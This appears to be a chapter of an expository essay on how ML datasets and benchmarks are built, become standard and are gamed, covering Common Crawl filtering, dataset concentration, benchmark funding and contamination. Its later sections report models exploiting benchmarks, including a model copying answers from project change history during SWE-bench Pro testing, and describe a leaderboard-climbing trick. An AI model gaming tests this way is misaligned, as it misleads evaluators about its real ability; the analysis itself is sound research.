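Language models are also pretrained, mostly on web text. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has been copying web pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them. DataComp also used Common Crawl to find its images.

Common Crawl is a sample of the web, though it is sometimes described as a copy of the internet. Stefan Baack interviewed its staff for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024). The crawler prioritizes sites well connected by links, so communities with little presence on the web are less likely to be included. English dominates the archive. Some important sites, including Facebook and the New York Times, block the crawler from most or all of their pages. Common Crawl also deliberately keeps hate speech, partly because researchers want to study it. Anyone who trains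 a model on the archive has to decide what to remove.

C4, a widely used dataset made from Common Crawl, kept about a ninth of its English source text after cleaning. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) before cleaning and 156 billion afterwards. One step removed every page that contained a word on a blocklist. Of what had survived the other steps, it removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages were therefore much longer than average, as one would expect, since a long page has more chances to contain a banned word.

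Other filters try to pick out good writing. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended from ordinary Common Crawl pages. It then favoured the Common Crawl pages that looked more like the first group, so a few older collections became the standard for choosing text for a much larger new one.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter used on GPT-3's training data and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. The scores were also a poor guide to other kinds of quality, such as whether a news story was factually reliable or whether a book had won a literary prize. The study did not measure how the filter affected GPT-3.

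Developers still reuse older standards. For RedPajama-V2 and Dolma, they filtered Common Crawl partly by how closely the text resembled Wikipedia. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) lists C4's quality rules among the steps used to make FineWeb, a newer and larger collection. It also describes FineWeb-Edu, a version made up of educational pages selected by a classifier. Developers now choose some filters by training models on the filtered data and comparing their benchmark scores, so old test sets influence new data in this way too.

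### Fingerprints in text

Text datasets can be distinguishable even when they are made from the same archive by similar rules. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all come from Common Crawl, and their makers removed duplicates and poor text in similar ways. For *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024), Mansour and Heckel trained a small language model to identify which of the three a text came from. The model was right 74.8% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. With only C4 and FineWeb to choose between, it scored about 88%, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63%. Mansour and Heckel have since updated the paper with newer models.

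Formatting accounts for part of the difference. Accuracy on C4 and FineWeb fell to 72.4% when Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, bullet points and similar marks. Vocabulary also plays a part, because a method that counted words and ignored their order still got 63.5% right. Even after GPT-4o-mini rewrote all the texts with instructions to avoid unnecessary formatting, accuracy was 66%.

The choice of dataset also affected how well models predicted other text. Mansour and Heckel measured this by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A small model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 30.5 on new text from C4 and 46.1 on text from RefinedWeb. A model trained on RefinedWeb had 35.1 on the RefinedWeb text. A model trained on the same total amount of text from a mixture of seven datasets had 32.8 on C4 and 37.4 on RefinedWeb, and it did better than any of the others on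 two outside benchmarks.

Liu and He found the same pattern in images. For each of six collections, training on that collection gave the best results on new pictures from it, but training on a mixture of all six gave the best average result. Combining sources therefore seems a more reliable remedy than enlarging one source. However, mixing datasets that all come from Common Crawl cannot add pages that the crawler never visited.

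### When a model's output becomes data

Differences between text datasets also persist in the text generated by models trained on them. Mansour and Heckel had three public language models, each pretrained on a different dataset, generate text from a single starting token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched this text to the right dataset 89.2% of the time, compared with 89.8% for text from the datasets themselves. The differences remained detectable even though the models had trained on large amounts of text, up to 2.5 trillion tokens for DCLM-7B.

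The method can also roughly estimate how much of a model's training data came from each source. The classifier was tested on the output of a model trained on books, Wikipedia, computer code and Common Crawl, and the share of output it assigned to each source was close to that source's share of the training data. It did less well with C4 and Common Crawl, which is unsurprising because C4 is part of Common Crawl.

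All of these models had only been pretrained. Developers train most commercial models further to follow instructions, often using another model's answers. Training a model on the output of a stronger one is called distillation, and it gives source data another way to carry over. The second model can learn patterns from the first even if its developers never see the first model's training data.

Mansour and Heckel suggest that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its V3 model on the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o to questions from OpenHermes, a public collection of artificial training conversations. They sent the OpenHermes questions to several models and trained a small classifier to tell pairs of models apart by their answers. The classifier could distinguish most pairs fairly well, but it was wrong 48.7% of the time with GPT-4o and V3, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A much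 stronger classifier was still wrong 30% of the time on this pair. The two models were considerably easier to tell apart with questions from two other collections.

To test whether distillation could make two models write alike, researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 questions. The stronger of two classifiers could tell the models' answers apart 97.4% of the time before fine-tuning and 79.8% afterwards, so Qwen's answers became more like GPT-4o's but kept much of their own style. The result shows that distillation can make models write more alike, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek used distillation, because two companies' models could also give similar answers if the companies bought or downloaded the same training data.

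Model output can also enter datasets unintentionally. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* reports that C4 already contained a significant amount of machine-generated text, such as automatic translations, and predicts that the share will grow. FineWeb and similar datasets also draw on later crawls, so their makers probably collected more machine-generated text.

### From traces to harm

Writers on datasets often claim more than this evidence supports. Ciston (2025) writes in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* that traces of the training data remain in a model "no matter how it is used next." That is not always true, because fine-tuning every layer on suitable data removed the planted trace in the yellow-square experiments. Luccioni writes in *9 Ways To See A Dataset* that the biases in ImageNet "percolate" into later uses, and gives predictive policing as an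 example. The essay does not name a police system that started from ImageNet's weights or cite a test of one.

Steed and Caliskan raise a similar worry about HireVue, a company whose software assessed job candidates from video interviews. They say the software used models similar to the ones they tested and could have discriminated against candidates. But they did not test the software, and its models may have had different training data and fine-tuning.

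The worry is still reasonable, because experiments have shown separately that pretrained models contain stereotyped associations and that some associations survive fine-tuning. A company with little data of its own could easily fine-tune such a model and carry stereotypes into its own system without noticing. Luccioni and Crawford acknowledge that they cannot know how many commercial systems have used ImageNet, because companies rarely disclose it. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

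Raji and Buolamwini audited commercial face analysis products but could not see what data the products had been trained on. To connect an old dataset to a present harm, someone would have to build the same product twice, once from weights trained on that dataset and once from different weights, and compare how each version affects the people it is used on. The companies that sell these products are in the best position to do this because they have the weights and the customers.

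## How a few datasets become the standard

Machine learning researchers tend to choose the same few datasets for practical reasons, whether or not those datasets are the best available. A flaw in one of these datasets matters more because many systems start from it.

### Why researchers choose what others chose

A researcher with a new method needs earlier results to compare it with. If the earlier papers used ImageNet, it is easiest to use ImageNet too and copy their scores into a table. With a newer dataset, the researcher would have to rerun every rival method, and reviewers might suspect that the rivals were set up carelessly. Each paper that uses ImageNet also adds a score for later papers to compare with, so the next researcher has a slightly stronger reason to use it.

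Datasets that are available early have an advantage. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 517 papers about programs that suggest items such as films and products. Papers on a wide range of topics used MovieLens, a family of film-rating datasets. Most studies of federated recommendation, in which data stay on separate devices, relied on it even though it wasn't designed for that purpose. But datasets that suit a task better can overcome this advantage. Most researchers who predict a visitor's next click within a browsing session use YooChoose and Diginetica, for example.

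YooChoose and a widely used set of Yelp reviews both came from competitions. Competitions attract entrants, who leave with working code for the dataset. Libraries that download the data and compute the score also make it easy to try a method on a dataset. Reviewers add pressure toward familiar datasets. According to *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021), researchers reuse recognisable benchmarks to make their work look legitimate, even when a more specific dataset might suit the problem better.

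### Allies and bandwagons

The French sociologist Bruno Latour argued in *Science in Action* (1987) that a scientific claim becomes a fact only when other people take it up and build on it. Its author therefore has to recruit allies, such as colleagues, funders and instruments, and stop them from changing the claim into something else. ImageNet's early years fit this description. To recruit allies, Li's team handed out pens and partnered with the established PASCAL VOC contest. The team also withheld the test labels so that every entrant had to accept the same scoring.

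In a 1988 study of cancer research, Joan Fujimura examined why many laboratories turned to molecular biology in the 1980s, when a theory about cancer-causing genes was combined with standard techniques for manipulating DNA. A laboratory that adopted both could choose problems it was likely to finish, win grants for them and train students in methods that were in demand. Fujimura called this a bandwagon because each laboratory that joined made it easier for the next to do so. A benchmark offers a doctoral student similar advantages by providing data, code and a score to beat.

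Latour gives more weight to what a dataset's makers do to promote it, and Fujimura to how easily the dataset fits into other people's work. The Pima diabetes table matches Fujimura's account better, since Sigillito donated it to a repository and its users then made it a standard. In both accounts, a dataset can become the standard without being the best one.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence on what distinguishes popular datasets. It compares 20 of the most used vision and language datasets with 20 of the least used, all with first results from 2018. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, while none of the unpopular ones did. Ten of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with four of the unpopular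 ones. Popular datasets also served more kinds of task. Coming from a competition made no visible difference, as two popular datasets and three unpopular ones did.

A sample of only 40 datasets is too small to support much of a conclusion about competitions. It is also hard to tell whether the other differences are causes. A dataset may be widely used because it suits several tasks, or people may try it on several tasks because it is already popular.

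### Counting uses in Papers With Code

Koch and colleagues used Papers With Code, a website that Meta closed in 2025, to measure how unequal dataset use had become. In June 2021 they downloaded records of 4,384 datasets and 60,647 papers that the site linked to them. The researchers included Denton and Hanna, who had helped propose the research programme that the study tests.

The links were unreliable because the site's software could count a dataset as used whenever its name appeared several times in a paper. Koch and colleagues therefore dropped any use where the paper and the dataset had no task in common. They also dropped datasets that only their makers had used. For the first analysis they kept the 133 largest broad tasks, such as image generation, which covered 49,008 uses of 2,063 datasets. They treated the researchers working on each task as a community and asked how evenly each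 community spread its work over the datasets it used.

Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets, and x̄ is the average number of uses per dataset. The top of the fraction adds up the differences in use between all pairs of datasets, counting each pair twice. G is 0 if papers use every dataset equally often and approaches 1 as one dataset accounts for nearly all uses.

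Suppose a community uses four datasets 70, 20, 5 and 5 times. The differences between the six pairs are 50, 65, 65, 15, 15 and 0, which add up to 210, or 420 when each pair is counted twice. The average is 25 uses per dataset, so the denominator is 2 × 4² × 25 = 800, and the Gini coefficient G is 420/800 = 0.525.

With four datasets, G cannot exceed 0.75 even if one of them accounts for every use. Koch and colleagues correct for this by multiplying G by n/(n − 1), here 4/3, which gives a corrected value of 0.70.

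### The rise from 2015 to 2020

By 2020 the median task had a corrected Gini coefficient of 0.60. For comparison, Koch and colleagues cite income Gini coefficients of 0.41 for the United States and 0.63 for South Africa.

A rise over time could reflect changes in the tasks, since new and small communities may concentrate on few datasets because they have little choice. Koch and colleagues therefore fitted a beta regression, a model for outcomes between 0 and 1, to the coefficient of each task in each year. They controlled for the number of papers the task had that year, its age, and whether it belonged to computer vision, language processing or general methodology. They also gave each task its own baseline, so that a persistently concentrated task would not be mistaken for a trend. For a task of average size and age, the model predicts that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

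The rise in concentration was significantly weaker in language processing. Concentration there increased slightly under some versions of the model and decreased under others. The difference between language and the other fields was no longer significant when Koch and colleagues included smaller broad tasks. They suggest that text may be easier to collect and label than other data, or that larger language communities are better able to make their own datasets, but leave the question open.

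Koch and colleagues describe the general trend as concentration "on fewer and fewer datasets", but a Gini coefficient can't show that. If five new datasets, each used once, join the four in the example, the leading dataset's share falls from 70% to 67%. The corrected coefficient nevertheless rises from 0.70 to 0.82, because the community now has more datasets that hardly anyone uses. The researchers found the same trend with Pielou evenness, but that measure has the same weakness. In the example it falls from 0.63 to 0.50, which also looks like growing concentration.

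The communities were making many new datasets during those years, so some of the rise may come from a growing number of little-used datasets. Some may also come from each task's leading dataset taking a larger share of uses. Data on that share would help separate the two causes, but Koch and colleagues do not report how it changed.

### Borrowing from other tasks

Koch and colleagues' second analysis covered 960 datasets whose original task they could identify from the papers that introduced them. For each community, they calculated the share of its dataset uses that involved datasets made for a different task, and the share of the datasets it used that were made for its own task. The table gives the medians.

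| Field | Use of borrowed datasets | Datasets made for the task |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Methodology | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language processing | 27.4% | 76.0% |

The typical community made most of the datasets it used, but did most of its work on datasets made elsewhere. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49% of papers used datasets made for that task, and only one of the most popular datasets, a collection of faces called FFHQ, was made for it.

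Borrowing a dataset for a new task is not necessarily a mistake. Some researchers add new labels to suit the task, while others use the dataset unchanged, and the data do not distinguish these cases. Koch and colleagues say it is not yet clear how much the practice harms the validity of results.

### Twelve institutions

The third analysis grouped 43,140 uses of 1,933 datasets by the institution each dataset came from. It identified the institution by the affiliation of the dataset paper's last author, who in this field is often the head of the group. Twelve institutions, mostly Western universities and companies, accounted for more than half of all uses. The Gini coefficient, which measures how unequally the uses were distributed among all the institutions, had risen above 0.80 in recent years.

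When Koch and colleagues relaxed their rule about shared tasks, datasets from nine institutions accounted for half the uses, with Princeton, Stanford and Microsoft at the top. Princeton probably ranks so high largely because of ImageNet, and AT&T probably ranks fourth because of MNIST. A single dataset can put an institution on this list, so being on it is not evidence that the institution tried to dominate the field. The count also assigns each dataset entirely to one author's employer, regardless of who funded it.

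Koch and colleagues looked at who funded the eight leading datasets for one task, face recognition. Four of them, accounting for about a third of the uses, got all their funding from companies, the US military or the Chinese government. One of these was MS-Celeb-1M, the collection of celebrity photographs that Microsoft withdrew.

### Counts from other sources

Ott and colleagues also found that the most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%, while in computer vision the top 5% appeared in as many as the other 95%. This fits the finding that language researchers spread their attention more widely, but it doesn't independently confirm it, because both findings rely on data from Papers With Code.

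The site's coverage was incomplete. Koch and colleagues searched it for papers from ten major conferences and found 38.9% of those from 2015 and 68.8% of those from 2020. Most of the missing papers had few citations. Ott and colleagues estimated that the site held about a third of the papers with state-of-the-art results on 20 sampled datasets. Their estimate rests on 14 such papers in a sample, so the true share could plausibly be between a fifth and a half.

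Newer studies of single subfields do not use this source. Mancino and colleagues found 1,497 uses of 270 recommendation datasets in their 517 papers, and 46.1% of the datasets appeared only once. *LAND* (Cohen and Marcireau, 2026) studied 423 datasets for neuromorphic engineering, which builds sensors and computers modelled on nervous systems. The Gini coefficient of new citations reached 0.65 in 2025, its highest value so far. That figure is not directly comparable with Koch's, because researchers can cite a dataset without using it.

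Some fields rarely reuse datasets. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (Švábenský, Flanagan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,125 papers on educational data analysis and found 172 open datasets in 204 publications, barely more than one publication per dataset. The survey looked for data published alongside papers, which favours new datasets, but fields do not seem to settle on a standard automatically.

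The closest study of language model benchmarks is *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025). It scored benchmarks by citations and by how many programmers had bookmarked the code, then divided each score among the makers' institutions. It reports a Gini coefficient of 0.89 across institutions, with 31% of the total going to one institution and nearly half to the top three.

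The study is better evidence that influence is uneven than of how uneven it is. A language model supplied the authors' affiliations, and nobody merged different names for the same institution. The figures are also inconsistent. Cebrian and colleagues put the sum of the squared shares, a common measure of market concentration, at 0.042, but an institution with a 31% share would contribute 0.096 by itself.

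Anyone who wants to repeat Koch's study now needs another source. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a collection that held 101,955 results on 635 benchmarks in June 2026. The collection contains too many English-language benchmarks and leading models to represent the whole field.

### Who makes the current benchmarks

The developers of leading AI models now strongly influence which benchmarks become standard, because rivals want to compare their own scores with the ones those developers announce. These developers can also drop a benchmark quickly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The strongest models were already close to the maximum score on both. Indian models had their best results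 on these two tests, so their developers lost their most favorable comparison with the leading models.

In June 2026, R&D World (2026) compared recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI on six benchmarks. Their makers are a mixture of universities, nonprofits and companies:

| Benchmark | What models do | Main makers |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | OpenAI, from a Princeton benchmark |
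| SWE-bench Pro | Fix harder software faults | Scale AI |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts online | OpenAI |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a computer | University of Hong Kong and partners |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work by typed commands | Stanford and the Laude Institute |

OpenAI helped create two of the tests used to compare its own models with competitors'. Scale AI, which helped create another two, sells training data to AI developers, and Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025. Neither fact shows that the tests are unfair. Anthropic evidently still finds OpenAI's tests useful, since it reported results on SWE-bench Verified in June, after OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark because of unreliable grading.

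Companies that build products on these models make benchmarks too. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5 cited a finance test by Hebbia, which sells AI tools to financial firms, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 led a test by Zapier, whose software automates office work. These companies have good reason to want accurate comparisons because they must choose a model themselves, but they naturally test the work their own customers do.

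Scores reported under the same benchmark name may come from different tests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. These scores don't show which model is better at operating a computer.

### Who pays

The best-known dispute over funding concerns FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The contributors therefore could not consider OpenAI's role when they agreed to help, and readers had to judge the score without knowing that the company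 being tested had paid for the test. OpenAI's access does not show that it trained the model on the problems.

Running a benchmark can also be expensive. ARC-AGI-3, from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, tests how efficiently models learn the rules of unfamiliar games. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts the cost of one evaluation at $20,700 for Claude Opus 5 and $25,100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Few university groups could afford to test many models at these prices, whereas MNIST users needed only a free download and a computer.

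Benchmark makers also gain from the arrangement. When GPT-6 Astra came out, The Next Web (2026) quoted Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model had effectively reached human parity on the foundation's test. The developer gets an outside judge, and the foundation gets publicity for its benchmark.

### Quality, coordination or habit

Some datasets may be used more than others because they are better. Some data, such as medical records and logs from self-driving cars, are also available to only a few institutions. Koch and colleagues accept that a field needs some concentration on shared datasets, because researchers have to study a benchmark together before they can trust or reject it. Cebrian and colleagues go further and describe concentrated influence as useful coordination that makes results comparable as the number of models grows.

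Some datasets don't become standard because other researchers can't get them. Of the recommendation datasets that Mancino and colleagues traced, 47 were proprietary and another 30 were not shared. Of the 186 with a link, 23 had broken links.

An audit allows a rough check of the idea that datasets become standard because of their quality. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to look for faults such as wrong answers and impossible instructions in 168 benchmarks. Some came from a major conference, and others had appeared in at least two of five recent model announcements by American and Chinese companies. The agent found a major fault in 11.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro and 5.6% of those in Terminal-Bench 2, compared with 14.1% for all the coding benchmarks. The rate was 16.3% for OSWorld-Verified, against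 20.6% for agent benchmarks generally, and 27.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, against 25.7% for science benchmarks.

The popular benchmarks were therefore somewhat cleaner in three cases out of four. The agent raised some false alarms, so the exact rates are uncertain. A benchmark may also be cleaner because it is popular, since more people are using it and can report faults. Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers, for instance, had proposed fixes to 22 tasks.

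A simulation by Cebrian and colleagues shows that concentration does not require any difference in quality. Evaluators arrive one at a time, and each either publishes a new benchmark or picks an existing one with a probability proportional to:

A^1.5 × e^(−βO)

A is the benchmark's past popularity, O grows with repeated use, and β sets how strongly evaluators avoid overused tests. The formula has no term for benchmark quality. A single benchmark still became dominant when almost nobody published new ones. Even a low rate of new benchmarks prevented this, while making evaluators more averse to overused tests had little effect.

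Koch and colleagues are less hopeful about relying on new datasets, because most communities already make plenty of them and then work on borrowed ones. They want funders to pay for high-quality datasets at institutions with fewer resources. The simulation cannot be used to test whether that would work because it does not model institutions, so a new benchmark from Google would count the same as one from a university that had never made one.

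## How developers shape models toward a benchmark

When a field compares scores on a few benchmarks, developers have good reason to raise those scores. They can do so at every stage, from designing the model to setting the test conditions. Most of the methods are legitimate, and many also make the model better at the task, but nobody can tell from a leaderboard alone how much of a gain comes from that improvement.

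### Choosing designs by their test scores

Developers of an image classifier have to choose how many layers it has, how fast its weights change during training, and much else, and they usually do this by training several versions and comparing them. Textbooks recommend comparing them on a validation set, which is separate from the training and test sets, and using the test set once at the end. But researchers also see the test scores of published models and copy the designs that did well, so the test set influences their choices even if they follow this rule. Researchers mostly did not follow the rule with ImageNet. The contest organisers withheld the test labels, so most papers report scores on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public. Researchers have used those same images to choose between designs for more than a decade.

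Repeated use should inflate scores because it rewards luck. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and every model under comparison would get 80% right on an endless supply of similar ones. On these particular 1,000, chance typically moves each score up or down by:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

Here p is the model's true accuracy and n is the number of questions. A developer who tries many such models and reports only the best will report a score that is too high.

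| Models tried | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 81.9% |
| 100 | 83.2% |
| 1,000 | 84.1% |

On new questions, the winner would score 80%. The figures in the table are for models that make their mistakes independently. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which makes the inflation smaller, as Mania and colleagues showed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). A larger test also reduces the inflation. With 100,000 questions, the best of 1,000 models would score only about 0.4 points too high.

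The inflation can be much worse if a developer combines information from many scores. In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt describe a way to climb a leaderboard without looking at the data. On a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions, a developer could submit 1,000 sets of random answers. About half would score slightly above 50%. The developer could then keep those sets and answer each question by majority vote among them. The combined answers would score about 57%, although they reflect no knowledge of the subject and would get 50% on new questions.

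### New pictures for an old test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked whether years of reuse had inflated ImageNet scores. They collected 10,000 new pictures from Flickr and had Mechanical Turk workers judge them, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures. With one guess per picture, AlexNet, the 2012 winner, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and PNASNet, a much newer network, from 82.9% to 72.2%.

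Recht and colleagues concluded that this drop came from the new pictures being somewhat harder, rather than from reuse of the old ones. If researchers had been fitting their designs to the old pictures, the later models should have lost the most, since they came after years of such fitting, but they lost slightly less than the earlier models. The ranking of the models also hardly changed, and each point gained on the old pictures went with a little more than one point on the new ones. On a new set limited to pictures that nearly all workers had accepted, the models scored about two points higher than on the original set.

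*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, later explained much of the difference. Recht's team had tried to match the two sets by the share of workers who accepted each picture, but that share is a noisy estimate when only a few workers judge each picture. Correcting for the noise left about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

Contests show a similar pattern. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues compared public leaderboard scores from more than a hundred contests on the website Kaggle with scores on data that entrants could not see until the end, and reported little sign of serious inflation. Blum and Hardt described a real danger, but people trying to build a good classifier do not behave like people attacking a leaderboard.

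The new ImageNet pictures still came from the web and showed the same thousand categories, so they cannot show whether the gains carried over to other uses. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2019), Kornblith, Shlens and Le took 16 networks trained on ImageNet and applied them to 12 other image datasets. Networks with higher ImageNet scores also tended to do better on the other datasets, with a correlation of 0.96 when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network and 0.99 when they kept the network fixed and trained only a new final layer. However, some training techniques that slightly raised the ImageNet score made the fixed networks worse on other datasets.

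Most of the 12 datasets contained web photographs much like ImageNet's. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt therefore chose six datasets that people had collected for practical purposes, including pictures from wildlife cameras, satellites and eye clinics. They tested 19 networks whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57% to 83%. On several of the six datasets, higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently improve performance. ImageNet accuracy was therefore a much less reliable guide to choosing a network for specialised images, such as retinal scans, than for ordinary photographs.

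### Selecting training data by benchmark score

ImageNet contestants competed mainly on model design, because everyone had the same training pictures. Developers of language models can also choose what to train on, and they often choose by benchmark score. *DataComp-LM* (2024), by Jeffrey Li, Alex Fang and colleagues, turned this choice into a contest. Entrants start from the same 240 trillion tokens of web text and use the same training recipes, so only their selection of text differs. They score the resulting models on up to 53 tasks.

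The organisers' best filter was a simple classifier that kept the top tenth of pages. They tried several sources of good text as examples for the classifier, and Wikipedia did worse than a mixture of OpenHermes (the collection of artificial training conversations) and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Both parts of that mixture consist largely of questions or instructions followed by helpful answers, which is roughly what a model has to produce on many benchmarks. The organisers used test scores to choose which kind of writing counted as good, although the filter copies no test questions.

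The educational collection FineWeb-Edu came about in a similar way. Its makers had a language model grade several hundred thousand web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, trained a classifier on the grades, and kept pages that scored at least 3. A model trained on the result scored 37% on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 33% for one trained on unfiltered FineWeb. On a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. A stricter cutoff raised scores on knowledge tests further but lowered them on two tests of everyday common sense. In choosing the cutoff, the makers had to decide which benchmarks mattered more, and that decision affects every model trained on FineWeb-Edu.

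None of this is cheating, and training on more textbooks probably does make a model better at science. But when developers discard nine-tenths of the web, the chosen benchmarks give them no reason to keep text that is useful only for things those benchmarks don't test.

### Practising the task

Developers can train a model on examples that resemble the test. Many benchmarks come with a training set, which encourages this, and developers can write more examples or have a model generate them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this *training on the test task* and distinguish it from training on the test questions themselves, which is malpractice.

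*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) examined how training models on the kind of task a benchmark tests affects their scores. Newer language models did better on MMLU and on grade-school mathematics problems than older ones trained with as much computation. When the researchers gave 56 models the same extra training on each task before testing them, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared. This suggests that the newer models did better mostly because they had already had more training on this kind of question.

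A private test set does not prevent such practice. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps some of the abstract puzzles in its earlier ARC-AGI tests hidden, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes one set as fully private and theoretically free from leakage. Developers can still train on the public puzzles, or on thousands of imitations. ARC Prize (2025) reported a sign of such training. A model's reasoning referred to the colours in which people usually see the puzzles, although its prompt contained only numbers.

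### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that test questions or their answers are in the training data. Developers rarely need to add them deliberately, because they collect training text from the web, where people post and discuss benchmarks.

One way to check whether a model has been shaped toward a benchmark is to write a new test of the same kind. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some models did up to 8 points worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets. The models whose scores fell most also tended to be better at reproducing the old problems word for word, although memorisation explained only part of the difference.

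Software benchmarks are harder to keep out of training data. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and hidden tests check whether the model's change works. The programmers' fixes and the projects' release notes are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark that February, 18 months after publishing it.

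The company first grew suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that company reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the software it was supposed to repair, had added such a setting in about version 4.1. The model evidently had information about later versions of the code.

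OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers and prompted the others to reproduce what they had memorized, while trying not to give too much away itself. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID, reproduced details of both the description and the fix. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but it does not show how many points that added to their scores, and OpenAI gives no estimate.

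The benchmark also had faulty grading. Engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for repairs to faults that the description left out. The engineers examined only problems that o3 had trouble with, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty problems still make up 16% of its 500. A capable model with no memory of the fixes might therefore score no higher than about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and near the limit, a model's memory of the fixes can affect its score more than its skill does.

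OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases of recall. Less than five months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's problems were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8. By then, the share of the 731 public problems that leading models solved had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

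To reach 80.3%, the best model must have passed about a third of the broken problems, even if it solved every sound one. Many of those passes could be due to lax tests that accept incomplete repairs. In the remaining cases, the model met requirements that the description did not state, so it either guessed them correctly or had memorized the solution.

Estimates of how many problems are broken vary. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, puts the share of unsolvable problems at 15–24%, while Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used an AI agent that found a major fault in 11.6%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied answers from the projects' stored history of changes during the test.

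### Submitting many private variants

Some leaderboards have no fixed questions to leak. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type in any request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where the chance that model A beats model B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If they are equal, each side has an even chance, and if A leads by 100 points, it should win about 64% of the votes.

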